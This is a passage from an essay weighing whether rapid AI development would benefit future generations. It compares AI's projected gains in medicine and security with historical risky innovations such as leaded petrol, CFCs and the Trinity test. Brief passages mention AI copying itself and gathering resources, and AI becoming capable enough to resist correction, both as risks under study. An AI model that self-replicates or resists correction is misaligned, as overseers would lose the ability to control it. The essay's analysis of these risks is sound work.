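A third study, *Science at the Frontier* by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), which OpenAI published in November, surveyed academics using ChatGPT. Respondents imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI, and estimated how much sooner it would come with AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 72% of the 250 who answered expected AI to bring it forward by at least three years, and 21.6% by seven to ten. The respondents had applied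 for more access to AI, so their expectations are weak evidence about real acceleration. The question also assumed that the discovery would come without AI, so getting it three years sooner would matter a great deal to a patient who is dying now but hardly at all to someone born in 2100, who would have it either way.

### Medicine

Bostrom makes the largest medical claim. He expects superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and ways to restore old people to youthful health, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. His figure of 1,400 years of life is based on a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%. He calls the figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

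Amodei makes a more modest prediction in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he expects AI to compress "the progress that human biologists would have achieved" over 50 to 100 years into five to ten (quoted in *Levers for Biological Progress*, Asimov Press' response to the essay). He imagines AI preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

Amodei compares AI with what human biologists would have done, so he is describing gains that AI brings forward. In the strongest version of his prediction, a cure due in 2126 would arrive in 2036. If the disease strikes at 75, the earlier cure helps people born between 1961 and 2051, and about a quarter of those birth years are still to come. If it strikes at five, the earlier cure helps children born between 2031 and 2121. This is a large and real benefit to future people, but it ends after about a century.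 If human researchers would have cured a disease that strikes at 75 by 2100, finding the cure sooner does nothing for anyone born after 2026.

Rejuvenation might be different, because nobody knows whether human researchers would ever achieve it on their own. If they never did, everyone born after a successful AI transition could gain centuries of healthy life that they would not have had without AI. If they achieved it by 2300, many generations born before then could still benefit from AI. Bostrom doesn't need to settle this, since he counts only people who already exist, and they would be dead by 2300.

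AI-designed drugs have produced some early clinical results. The best known of these drugs is rentosertib, developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that kills many of those who get it. Researchers used AI to identify a protein to target and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, it took about 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate for further testing, and the drug then went through a safety trial in 78 healthy people.

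*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that a later trial in China gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. That is encouraging, because patients with this disease usually get worse. But each group had only about 18 people, and twelve weeks is too short to show whether the treatment helps patients live longer.

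No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. People disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1, the first small safety trials, but that the advantage may not last. One AI drug, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, failed to get past an early trial.

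To get many more drugs through clinical trials, AI would have to raise success rates in the later phases. Most drugs fail there, when doctors find out whether they work in patients. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3, so six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 90% and the other rates stayed the same, seven to nine would get through.

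Trials also take time. Amodei estimates that a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulatory systems, so one that AI invented in the fourth year of his compressed decade would reach patients after the decade had ended. He expects drugs with larger effects to need smaller trials. He also wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulation in place of some tests, and to accept early biological signs of benefit for diseases such as Alzheimer's. Accepting early signs could matter more than the speed of invention for therapies against ageing, because a trial that measured survival to 110 would take most of a lifetime.

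Regulators could make some of these changes without superintelligence, and patients would then also get human-invented drugs sooner. A fair estimate of AI's contribution should leave out the benefits that reform would bring by itself.

### Existential security

Existential security would matter more to distant generations than a cure for any disease. In the invented example, the background hazard is 0.1% a year, which gives humanity about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. If a safe superintelligence cut the hazard to 0.001% a year, the chance of lasting ten thousand years would rise to about 90%.

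Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could help states avoid war, counter new weapons, and advise leaders on the consequences of very large decisions. Amodei adds that approving new medicines faster could help defend against biological attacks.

A cure that comes twenty years late is still a cure for everybody born afterwards. A vaccine that comes after the pandemic it was meant for may be no use to anyone, if there is nobody left to take it. So bringing security forward can matter to every later generation, even if humanity would have reached it eventually. (How much it matters depends on how the other dangers change while humanity waits, and economists have modelled whether growth itself raises or lowers them.)

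Protection from catastrophe counts as a gain to later people even on the view that a person loses nothing by never being born. On that view, preventing extinction doesn't benefit later people, but not every catastrophe would end humanity. A nuclear war or an engineered plague could leave survivors whose great-grandchildren grow up poor and sick in a ruined country. Whoever is born into that future would live much worse than whoever is born into a peaceful one.

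It is less clear that humanity needs superintelligence for this. Treaties, vaccine stockpiles and telescopes that look for asteroids reduce risk without it. But Bostrom expects other powerful technologies to increase that risk. Reaching security without superintelligence would also require humanity to stop every state and company from building it for as long as anyone could.

Nobody has measured any reduction in existential risk due to AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could yet, since a few years without a catastrophe are very likely whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 0.01%. Some risks have also grown recently. Amodei regards the threat of frontier models to computer security as proven and thinks biological risks may soon follow. Institutions could also limit the benefits, because good advice on avoiding a war helps only if governments take it, and Amodei says that Congress can take several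 years to act.

The table sorts the gains by whether people would get them anyway and by who would be better off.

| Gain | Would people get it without superintelligence? | Which future people gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Much higher incomes | Yes if growth continues, no if it stalls | Those born before the slower path catches up, or everyone if it never does |
| Cures for diseases of old age | Many of them, on Amodei's comparison | None if human researchers would succeed by about 2100 |
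| Cures for childhood diseases | Many of them, on Amodei's comparison | Children who would have fallen ill in the years gained |
| Rejuvenation | Nobody knows | Possibly everyone, if human researchers would never succeed |
| Existential security | Perhaps, but new technologies may make it harder | Potentially every later generation |

### Narrow tools and general agents

If narrow scientific tools could provide most of these gains, future people could have them without the systems that many researchers fear most. Guy Raveh argues in a comment on Barnett's essay that most of AI's scientific advances so far have come from biological applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. He adds that these are separate from the large language models behind most current worries, so humanity could in principle develop the tools faster and the language models more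 slowly.

Barnett replies that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general agents that can take over many kinds of work. Medicine has to be manufactured, distributed and delivered as well as discovered, and he predicts that better medical AI alone would not reverse ageing or cure cancer. People worry about general agents because they could do almost anything a human worker can, and Barnett thinks this is also why they would speed up progress the most. If he is right, removing the danger would mean giving up some of the benefit.

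Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs are concentrated in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science. This supports the case for narrow tools but also suggests a limit to them, because nobody has comparable data on what keeps people healthy at 130 or how to prevent a world war.

Language models are also useful in the laboratory. Codreanu and colleagues find that scientists use them for analysis, coding and writing, and use specialised models for predictions and data, with little overlap. The two kinds of model make each other more valuable, so Raveh's plan to slow down language models would also reduce what the specialised models achieve. General models are moving into specialised work too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude, a general model, matched or outperformed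 leading human experts at designing proteins that bind to chosen targets.

However, a scientist who asks a language model to write code is a long way from handing a laboratory over to autonomous agents. In OpenAI's study, requests for AI to carry out research autonomously from start to finish made up only 0.4% of scientific messages. Most of the help scientists now get from chatbots would survive a decision to forgo systems that are at once general, autonomous and extremely capable, which is what Aguirre proposes. (This describes what scientists ask for in 2026. Agents that could run a laboratory well might add far more.)

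Barnett's MRI example also supports his case less than it appears to. It shows that medical progress depends on other industries, but people built those industries without general AI. With good narrow tools, people could presumably build the next ones too, only more slowly. His argument gives a strong reason to think that general agents would bring cures sooner, which matters most to people alive today and children born soon. It gives a much weaker reason to think that people in 2300 would lack those cures without general agents.

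He also overstates how closely danger is tied to usefulness. In the same essay, he says that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer with experience, and that language models have become both better at following instructions and more reliable at keeping to safety guidelines. An aeroplane that crashes less often is no less useful. General agents might need to be powerful to be useful, but the danger they pose at a given level of power can still change.

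Narrow tools have the most trouble replacing general agents in existential security. They could design vaccines or detect a new virus in sewage, which might reduce the danger from pandemics a good deal. It is harder to imagine a narrow tool keeping the peace between nuclear powers for a thousand years. But it isn't obvious that a superintelligence could do that either, unless those powers were willing to listen to it or it could force them to.

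## Learning from earlier risky innovations

Most people alive today are better off because earlier generations took chances with new technology, and defenders of fast AI development often treat this as a reason to expect that our descendants will be glad we took ours. But some of those chances went badly for people who had not yet been born. Before using the past as a guide to AI, we need to know what people knew when they took each risk, who was hurt, who gained, and whether they had a slower or safer way to get the same thing. ("Better off" here compares whoever lives at a given date on each path.)

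### Smallpox inoculation

In June 1721, with smallpox spreading through Boston, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston inoculated his thirteen-year-old son and two people he held as slaves. Inoculation meant deliberately infecting someone with smallpox in the hope of a mild case followed by immunity. Many Bostonians feared it would only spread the disease, and one opponent threw a hand grenade, according to the City of Boston's *On this day in 1721, Dr. Zabdiel Boylston inoculates his son*. The fear was reasonable, because an inoculated patient could infect others.

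The James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* reports that 844 of the 5,759 Bostonians who caught smallpox naturally died (14.7%), compared with six of the 282 people inoculated (2.1%). Reports from across England a few years later show the same death rate after inoculation and a rate of 12.9% for natural smallpox. Critics complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and people in poor health, so their patients were already more likely to survive. That probably explains some of the difference, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the whole sevenfold gap.

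Inoculation made sense only for people who were likely to catch smallpox anyway, as Bostonians were. US Deadly Events' *1752 — Early in year through at least Summer, Small-Pox Epidemic, Boston, MA* compiles figures from several historians. These imply that about 6,100 people who had neither had smallpox before nor been inoculated stayed in town during the epidemic. About 5,500 of them caught the disease, and 9.1% of those died, compared with 1.5% of the inoculated. Staying in town uninoculated therefore carried about an 8% chance of death. This is close to Bostrom's picture of risky surgery, although the background risk in the invented example is far lower, at 0.1% a year.

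In Boston, the people who took the risk were mostly the people who gained from it. The exceptions were neighbours whom patients might infect and people who could not refuse inoculation, such as Boylston's slaves. Later generations gained much more. Historic Bostons' *Anti-vaxxers and the smallpox debate of 1721* recounts that many opponents had changed their minds by the end of the epidemic, and that inoculation continued until Edward Jenner developed his vaccine in the 1790s. Vaccination was far safer than inoculation and eventually eradicated smallpox, but nobody in 1721 could have chosen to wait for it, because nobody knew it was coming. Boylston could, however, have reduced the risk by keeping his patients away from other people until they had recovered.

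### British industrialisation

Britain's early factory workers waited a long time for their share of the new wealth. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Real wages in 1900 were therefore about two and a half times their 1780 level. But someone born in 1780 was sixty before wages began to keep up with output, and the largest gains went to that person's grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

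Allen thinks the delay contributed to the growth. New machines made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Factory owners saved and invested much of this profit. Once there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, wages rose along with output. If he is right, the first two generations of workers in effect helped pay for the prosperity of later ones.

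In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes much of this. He calculates that Allen's method gives a rise of 39% in output per worker, not 46%. With newer data, he finds that output per worker rose by 15.9% between 1770 and 1820 and workers' real earnings by 11.6%, a much smaller gap. He also finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed, and that profits' share grew mainly at the expense of landowners.

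Crafts's more important point for judging the gamble is that, under earlier economic conditions, Britain's fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. So although workers in 1820 were only slightly better off than workers in 1770, they were probably much better off than they would have been without industrialisation. Allen and Crafts disagree about who took the gains, but both describe two generations of slow wage growth followed by a much faster rise.

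Later generations also inherited a warmer climate. Nobody in 1780 could have foreseen this, since the first serious estimate of how much carbon dioxide from burning coal might warm the planet came in 1896. But ignorance excuses only part of the damage. Humanity released about 840 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1971 and 2009, according to Kharecha and Hansen's 2013 paper *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*. That is well over half of all the carbon dioxide released from fossil fuels up to 2009, and it was released after scientists had raised the alarm.

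Nobody knows how a slower industrial revolution would have turned out. It would have kept more people poor for longer, and it might have spared some of them the worst of the mills and slums. But Britain did restrict its factories in some ways. An 1833 law banned children under nine from most textile mills, and the government appointed inspectors to enforce it. In Allen's data, output per worker grew by 1.12% a year from 1830 to 1860, up from 0.63% in the previous thirty years. The law evidently didn't prevent this acceleration, though it probably didn't cause it either.

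### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The lead stopped engines from knocking, which let manufacturers build more powerful and efficient ones. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and several workers who made the additive died in 1924. The following year public-health experts, including Alice Hamilton, warned the government about putting it into the air of every city. Manufacturers replied that the small amounts in exhaust would do no harm. They also had an alternative in alcohol, which reduces knocking too and which General Motors' own chemists had tested.

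The people most harmed by leaded petrol were born decades after it was introduced. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that childhood lead exposure lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, or 824 million points in total. For those born between 1966 and 1970, the average loss was 5.9 points. The researchers used blood tests from 11,616 young children, but national testing began only in 1976, so they estimated earlier levels from sales of leaded petrol. They converted lead levels into lost IQ using studies from several countries. Their total also includes the effects of lead from paint and pipes, though petrol accounts for most of it.

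McFarland and his colleagues write that people at the time considered these lead exposures harmless. But McFarland has also called the findings "infuriating" because scientists have long known that lead is harmful, MDedge reports. Both can be true because everyone agreed that lead could poison people but disagreed about how little was enough. Companies and regulators mistakenly decided in favour of the product, which harmed children who had no say in the decision.

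Governments later phased the lead out. In early childhood, nearly all Americans born between 1966 and 1975 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the official level of concern in 2015, compared with only about 1% of those born between 2011 and 2015. The phase-out protected children born later but did not undo the harm to those already exposed. Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024) describes a later study by the same researchers, which found that the greatest losses of mental health from lead were in people born between 1965 and 1980.

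Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. They replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, which made kitchens safer. Nobody in 1930 had reason to think CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

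Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, agreeing to cut production of CFCs before scientists had established that they caused the ozone hole. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. Later treaty changes turned the cuts into a phase-out, and manufacturers found substitutes. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world around the middle of this century. Children born in 2050 will still have refrigerators, so in this case later generations will lose almost nothing because governments chose the slower, safer route.

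### Nuclear power

Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, because fossil fuels would probably have been used in its place. They calculate that it caused about 4,900 deaths in the same period. Nuclear power looks dangerous mainly because people compare it with having no power station at all, rather than with fossil fuels.

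To get the first number, they estimated how many people would have died if coal had supplied about 95% of the reactors' electricity and gas the rest. On their figures, coal kills about 29 people per terawatt-hour, gas about three and nuclear power less than 0.1, so if gas had replaced all the reactors, the number of deaths prevented would be roughly a tenth as large. The death rate for coal could also be four times higher or lower than their central value, and their upper estimate is more than 7.5 million lives saved, according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*. They later defended their main conclusion against a critic in *Response to comment by Rabilloud* (2013).

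The estimate of 4,900 deaths comes mostly from a model in which even tiny doses of radiation cause some cancers. Kharecha and Hansen suspect that the model overstates the harm, because a United Nations committee could firmly attribute only 43 deaths by 2006 to radiation from the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Other projections for Chernobyl run into the thousands, but even those would leave nuclear power far less deadly than coal.

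Nuclear power's effects on later generations are more mixed. They benefit because reactors prevented about 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. But they must also guard waste that will stay dangerous for many thousands of years, left over from generating electricity they will never use. This resembles Parfit's Risky Policy case, except that the likely alternative to nuclear power also harmed people in every generation. Kharecha and Hansen leave out deaths that might follow if nuclear materials helped more countries build weapons, because they see no meaningful way to estimate them. If a civil programme ever leads to a nuclear war, the balance of benefits and harms could be very different. Safer designs could have reduced some of the risk. The Chernobyl reactor, for example, lacked the full containment building that most Western reactors had.

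| Innovation | What people knew at the start | Who bore most of the harm | Who gained most | Slower or safer route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox inoculation | It could kill and spread infection | Patients and their neighbours | Patients, then everyone after them | Isolate patients; vaccination came 75 years later |
| Industrialisation | Mills were dangerous and towns filthy; nobody knew about warming | Early workers, and later people through the climate | Owners early on, then most people | Safer factories; a slower path overall is unknown |
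| Leaded petrol | Lead was a poison, but the harmful dose was in dispute | Children, mostly born decades later | Motorists and manufacturers | Alcohol or other fuels |
| CFCs | They seemed safe | People exposed to more ultraviolet light | Users of refrigerators and sprays | Substitutes, once chemists knew the danger |
| Nuclear power | Radiation could kill, and waste would last | Workers, people near accidents, future guardians of waste | People who would have breathed coal smoke | Safer reactor designs |

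### The Trinity test

None of these five innovations seemed likely to end humanity when people adopted it, but some of the physicists involved in the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, had considered whether it might. Three years earlier, Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If that released enough energy to make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread and burn the whole atmosphere.

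Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague examined whether a nuclear fire could spread through the air in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory. Such a fire can spread only if each patch of hot air produces energy faster than it loses it. Where the physicists were uncertain, they assumed the more dangerous case. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy, and that each fusion released as much energy as possible. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation that escapes, and the report concludes that these losses always exceed the gains. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for "Pacing the Frontier"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through the calculation and puts the smallest ratio of losses to gains at 1.6.

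The ratio falls that low only at temperatures of billions of degrees. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only a bomb much larger than those then under consideration could produce such temperatures. The air would also cool as it expanded, and the electrons in a large enough fireball would lose even more energy to light.

But the physicists allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

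Häggström sees the test as the one striking precedent for AI companies that risk everything. He says the project went ahead despite the report's inconclusive ending, but the report dates from 1946, the year after the test. It is harder to establish what the physicists believed in July 1945. The LessWrong post argues that they had settled the question by then, and casts doubt on the later recollection of Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project, that they had agreed on an acceptable probability of disaster. In a 1991 interview that undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, said that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". Bethe's statement is good evidence that the leading physicists were confident, but the report's closing sentence suggests that they were not quite certain.

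Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and they were right. In a similar calculation for the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American weapon designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Equally capable physicists made both calculations. So when a calculation gives a tiny chance of disaster, most of the danger may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

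Nobody has a calculation of this kind for AI. Häggström notes that OpenAI, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that more research was needed to characterise the risks. As he says, the wording resembles the end of the Los Alamos report. But the physicists could start from known laws and show that the fire would go out even on pessimistic assumptions. AI developers test a model on a sample of tasks and judge from the results how it will behave elsewhere, which gives much weaker grounds for confidence.

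### What survival can tell us

Humanity has survived many risky new technologies, but a form of survivor bias makes this unreliable evidence that the risks were small. If one of these technologies had caused extinction, nobody would be left to record it.

If 1,000 civilisations each took ten gambles with a 10% chance of extinction each time, about 349 would survive. If another 1,000 did the same with a 0.1% chance each time, about 990 would survive. Historians in all the surviving civilisations would see the same record of ten gambles and ten successes. If we started out thinking we were equally likely to be in either group, our survival could at most make the safer group about three times as likely as the other. Philosophers disagree about whether we may conclude even that much, since we could not have observed our own extinction.

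Disasters that fell short of extinction are more informative, because they leave survivors to record them. If humanity had run large risks of extinction for centuries, we might expect the historical record to contain many technological accidents that killed a tenth or a half of everyone alive. It contains none. This is some reassurance about past technologies, but it would reassure us about AI only if AI disasters also came in a range of sizes, with the small ones first.

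Most of the encouraging examples carried no risk of extinction. Inoculation could kill a patient and start an outbreak, but it could not have killed everyone. Even a long list of successful ventures that could not have ended humanity is poor evidence about one that might. The list is also selective, because people tend to think of steam engines and vaccines as innovations but of leaded petrol as a scandal, and so leave it out.

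In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) recommends treating the bomb's history as another traveller's account of a journey "in a nearby land" rather than as a map. The account can help us notice dangers and strategies we had not considered, but we can't use it to estimate how likely we are to develop advanced AI safely.

### Losses that people could repair

Leaded petrol and CFCs caused harm, and people later corrected much of it. Scientists identified the problem, governments restricted the products, and later generations have less lead in their blood and a recovering ozone layer. Wages in industrial Britain also caught up eventually. When we say that past innovation was beneficial overall, we are partly crediting these corrections.

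Extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake, while lock-in would leave people without the power to correct it. This difference matters for Barnett's argument that technologies become safe through use, as aeroplanes and anaesthetics did. After an aeroplane crash, investigators study the wreckage and engineers change the next aeroplane. This works because the failure is obvious and does not kill the people who investigate it.

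Half a century of very wide use did not make the damage from leaded fuel obvious, because a child who loses five IQ points looks like any other child. Motorists could have used the fuel forever without noticing anything wrong with their cars. The first warning about CFCs came from laboratory chemistry and calculation, more than ten years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Both examples count against Barnett's view that technologies seldom become much safer through narrow laboratory experiments or long thought about their dangers.

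Learning from use also takes time between versions. A commenter on Barnett's essay, titotal, agrees that society adapts to a technology as it spreads, but points out that adapting is harder when change is very quick. If AI becomes safe through experience, the case for speed is weaker when there is little time to learn from each model. Barnett could answer that AI's failures so far have been small enough to learn from. That fairly describes ordinary mistakes, but it is less clear that it applies to a failure that appears only once a system is capable enough to resist correction.

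### Good luck and good judgement

If Häggström's taxi driver had jumped the gap and landed safely, he would have been lucky, not wise. If we judge a society's decisions only by their results, we can mistake its luck for wisdom too.

The chemists who developed CFCs around 1930 were careful by the standards of their day, but they were also lucky to use chlorine, which they chose for reasons unrelated to ozone. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, later pointed out that if industry had used bromine compounds instead, there might have been an ozone hole everywhere and all year round by the 1970s, before scientists understood enough to explain it.

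Nuclear weapons are another example of a risky innovation, and they turned out to be very hard to make. Ord reports that the American bomb programme employed about one in every thousand people in the country at its peak, and that separating the right kind of uranium took about 60% of the budget. At first, only powerful states could build a bomb. If some cheap process had worked instead, small groups might have had nuclear weapons by the 1950s. The physicists who began the work did not know how hard a bomb would be to make, so civilisation's survival is little evidence that they were wise to pursue it.

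People have also been unlucky after deciding well. A Bostonian who accepted inoculation in 1721 and died had made a sensible choice, because the evidence suggested that going without it was riskier. Similarly, the outcome of the AI transition would not by itself show whether people had decided well, since a rushed transition could succeed and a carefully prepared one could end in disaster.

### The comparison with a slower path

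"Past innovation paid off" usually means that people live better now than they did before the innovation. To judge whether people introduced it at the right speed, we need to compare the present with what would have happened if they had introduced it more slowly or carefully, which we can rarely know.

A technology can be well worth having even when one avoidable decision about it is a serious mistake, as happened with leaded petrol. Americans were far richer in 1970 than in 1920, and cars contributed a good deal to that. But most of the benefit came from cars and fuel, which people could have had without exposing a generation of children to lead. Leaded petrol should therefore be compared with cars running on unleaded fuel, rather than judged by the overall rise in wealth.

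Industrialisation is the hardest case for critics of rapid innovation, because it gave later generations so much and nobody knows how a slower version would have gone. Innovators have also usually kept only a small share of the value they created, so the gains spread widely. But the example is difficult for Barnett, because he argues against slowing AI for the sake of the far future on the grounds that we can't predict a decision's effects over very long periods. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, replies that Barnett can't claim not to know the harms while assuming the benefits. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that rising living standards can't show whether progress also brings humanity's end closer.

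### What too much caution has cost

Optimists can reply that people also die because of caution, and that these deaths are overlooked because nobody counts those whom a missing technology would have saved. We can estimate some of these deaths for Boston's 1721 smallpox epidemic, when many opponents of inoculation objected on grounds of safety. Of the 5,759 people who caught smallpox naturally, 844 died. If all of them had instead accepted inoculation and had died at the same rate as Boylston's patients, about 120 would have died. The true saving would have been smaller if his patients were unusually healthy, but it would still have been hundreds of lives in one small town.

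Nuclear power is a modern example. In the financial year after the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear generation fell by 63% and its generation from fossil fuels rose by 26%, according to Kharecha and Hansen. They estimate that reactors in Germany had prevented about 117,000 deaths by 2009, yet Germany decided to close them all by 2022. Closing a reactor while coal plants are still running exposes people to more pollution. It also adds carbon dioxide that will still be warming the planet centuries from now, so excessive caution in this case harms future generations too.

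Barnett adds that imposing caution on a whole society usually means regulation and coercion, and he prefers to presume that people are free to innovate. This is a reasonable objection to reflexive caution, but the presumption is weaker when the innovator puts other people in danger. Motorists freely bought leaded petrol, but the children who breathed the exhaust had no more choice than if they had been coerced.

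The reply shows that going slowly is not automatically the safe choice, but not whether too much caution or too much boldness is the worse mistake with AI. The Bostonians who turned down inoculation could change their minds, and in later epidemics many did. Germany could in principle build reactors again. A society that has been too cautious can usually reverse course, though too late for the people who died in the meantime. It may not have that chance after being too bold with something that can end humanity.

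### Whether any precedent vindicates caution

Barnett says he cannot identify any historical case in which a general principle of caution before enormous events clearly proved right. He may well be right about his example, the Industrial Revolution, but the claim is too strong for history in general.

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest counterexample. Governments restricted a profitable and useful product based on a theory and incomplete evidence, the theory proved correct, and the restriction prevented much greater damage. Another example is thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, did not yet know that it caused birth defects, but she refused to approve it because its American distributor had not shown that it was safe. The babies affected were future people when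 these decisions were made. Thousands in other countries were born with missing or shortened limbs, but very few in the United States were, because Kelsey had insisted on better evidence.

Barnett could fairly answer that these cases are too narrow. Thalidomide was one drug, and CFCs were one family of chemicals with a known mechanism of harm. Neither required a society to slow down a technology that might transform everything. But humanity has hardly ever approached an event that many experts thought might end it, so there are very few precedents for either side. The lack of a case in which great caution succeeded is therefore weak evidence against caution, and haste has no long record of success either. In the nearest case, at Los Alamos, the physicists calculated whether the air would burn, and the check took them very little effort.

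The successful cases have features that a slower AI transition might lack. Kelsey could block thalidomide in the American market on her own, but a country that slows its own AI development remains exposed to what others build. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers could switch to other chemicals that kept food cold just as well, whereas narrow scientific tools would only partly substitute for advanced AI.

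## Checking whether ownership would spread the gains to people born later

Most British workers waited two generations for their share of the industrial revolution's wealth, and they received it mainly as wages. A mill worker in 1900 didn't need to own a mill to live better than her great-grandparents, because better machines had made her work worth more. Advanced AI might create far more wealth than steam power did. But if machines can do the work of people born later without their help, those people may have nothing to offer that the machines' owners would pay for.

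### How new technology has reached people born later

Besides raising wages, technology has benefited later generations through falling prices, expiring patents, taxes that pay for schools and hospitals, and inheritance. How fast the benefits reach them depends partly on what the technology's owners choose to do. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two life-saving inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors got forceps only after a Flemish surgeon published a similar design in 1723. Most of the mothers and babies who had died for lack of forceps by then were born after the invention. Volvo introduced its three-point seat belt in 1959 and let every carmaker copy it for free. The belt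 has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Most inventions fall between these extremes. A patent lasts about twenty years, and then anyone may use the idea, so an expensive medicine is often cheap by the next generation.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of an invention's value its inventors keep, counting only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains his method. For American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, he estimated that innovators captured 7% of an invention's benefit to society in the first year, and that this share shrank by 20% a year as rivals imitated the invention, patents expired and better products appeared. Society goes on benefiting as the share shrinks, so innovators keep only about 2.2% of an invention's value over its whole life. (Discounting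 future benefits at about 9% a year reproduces this figure.) At these rates, when a child born in the year of the invention turns twenty, the innovator is getting less than a tenth of 1% of that year's benefit.

Nordhaus's estimate fits the record of American companies, whose profits after tax averaged 5.9% of capital over forty years. That is very close to what the capital cost them, which leaves little room for large profits from innovation. The estimate also suggests that investors in the dot-com boom were too hopeful. Technology firms rose in value by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, which would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the benefits they created. On Nordhaus's estimate, the rise should have been about $400 billion.

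The figure is an average, and AI companies might keep more than 2.2% if rivals can't easily copy them. A more basic problem with applying it to superintelligence is that the other 98% went to customers and workers, and most of those customers had wages to spend. Low prices would help someone with a small income, but not someone with no income.

### Why automation could end the gains through wages

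The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that AI could make inequality between families permanent. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich save more and earn higher returns, so wealth tends to concentrate over the generations unless wars or reckless heirs interrupt the process.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past. Capital (everything productive except labour, such as machines and buildings) needed workers to operate it. A carpenter gains little from a third hammer. Similarly, as the rich accumulated capital, each extra unit earned less and the workers who used it earned more. This kept capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. A review of 2,419 estimates found strong evidence that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

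Full automation would remove this correction. Trammell and Patel use the term for a world where machines are plentiful and can make every product or a close substitute. An extra robot then doesn't need an extra worker, so robots stay profitable as they multiply, and nearly all income goes to their owners.

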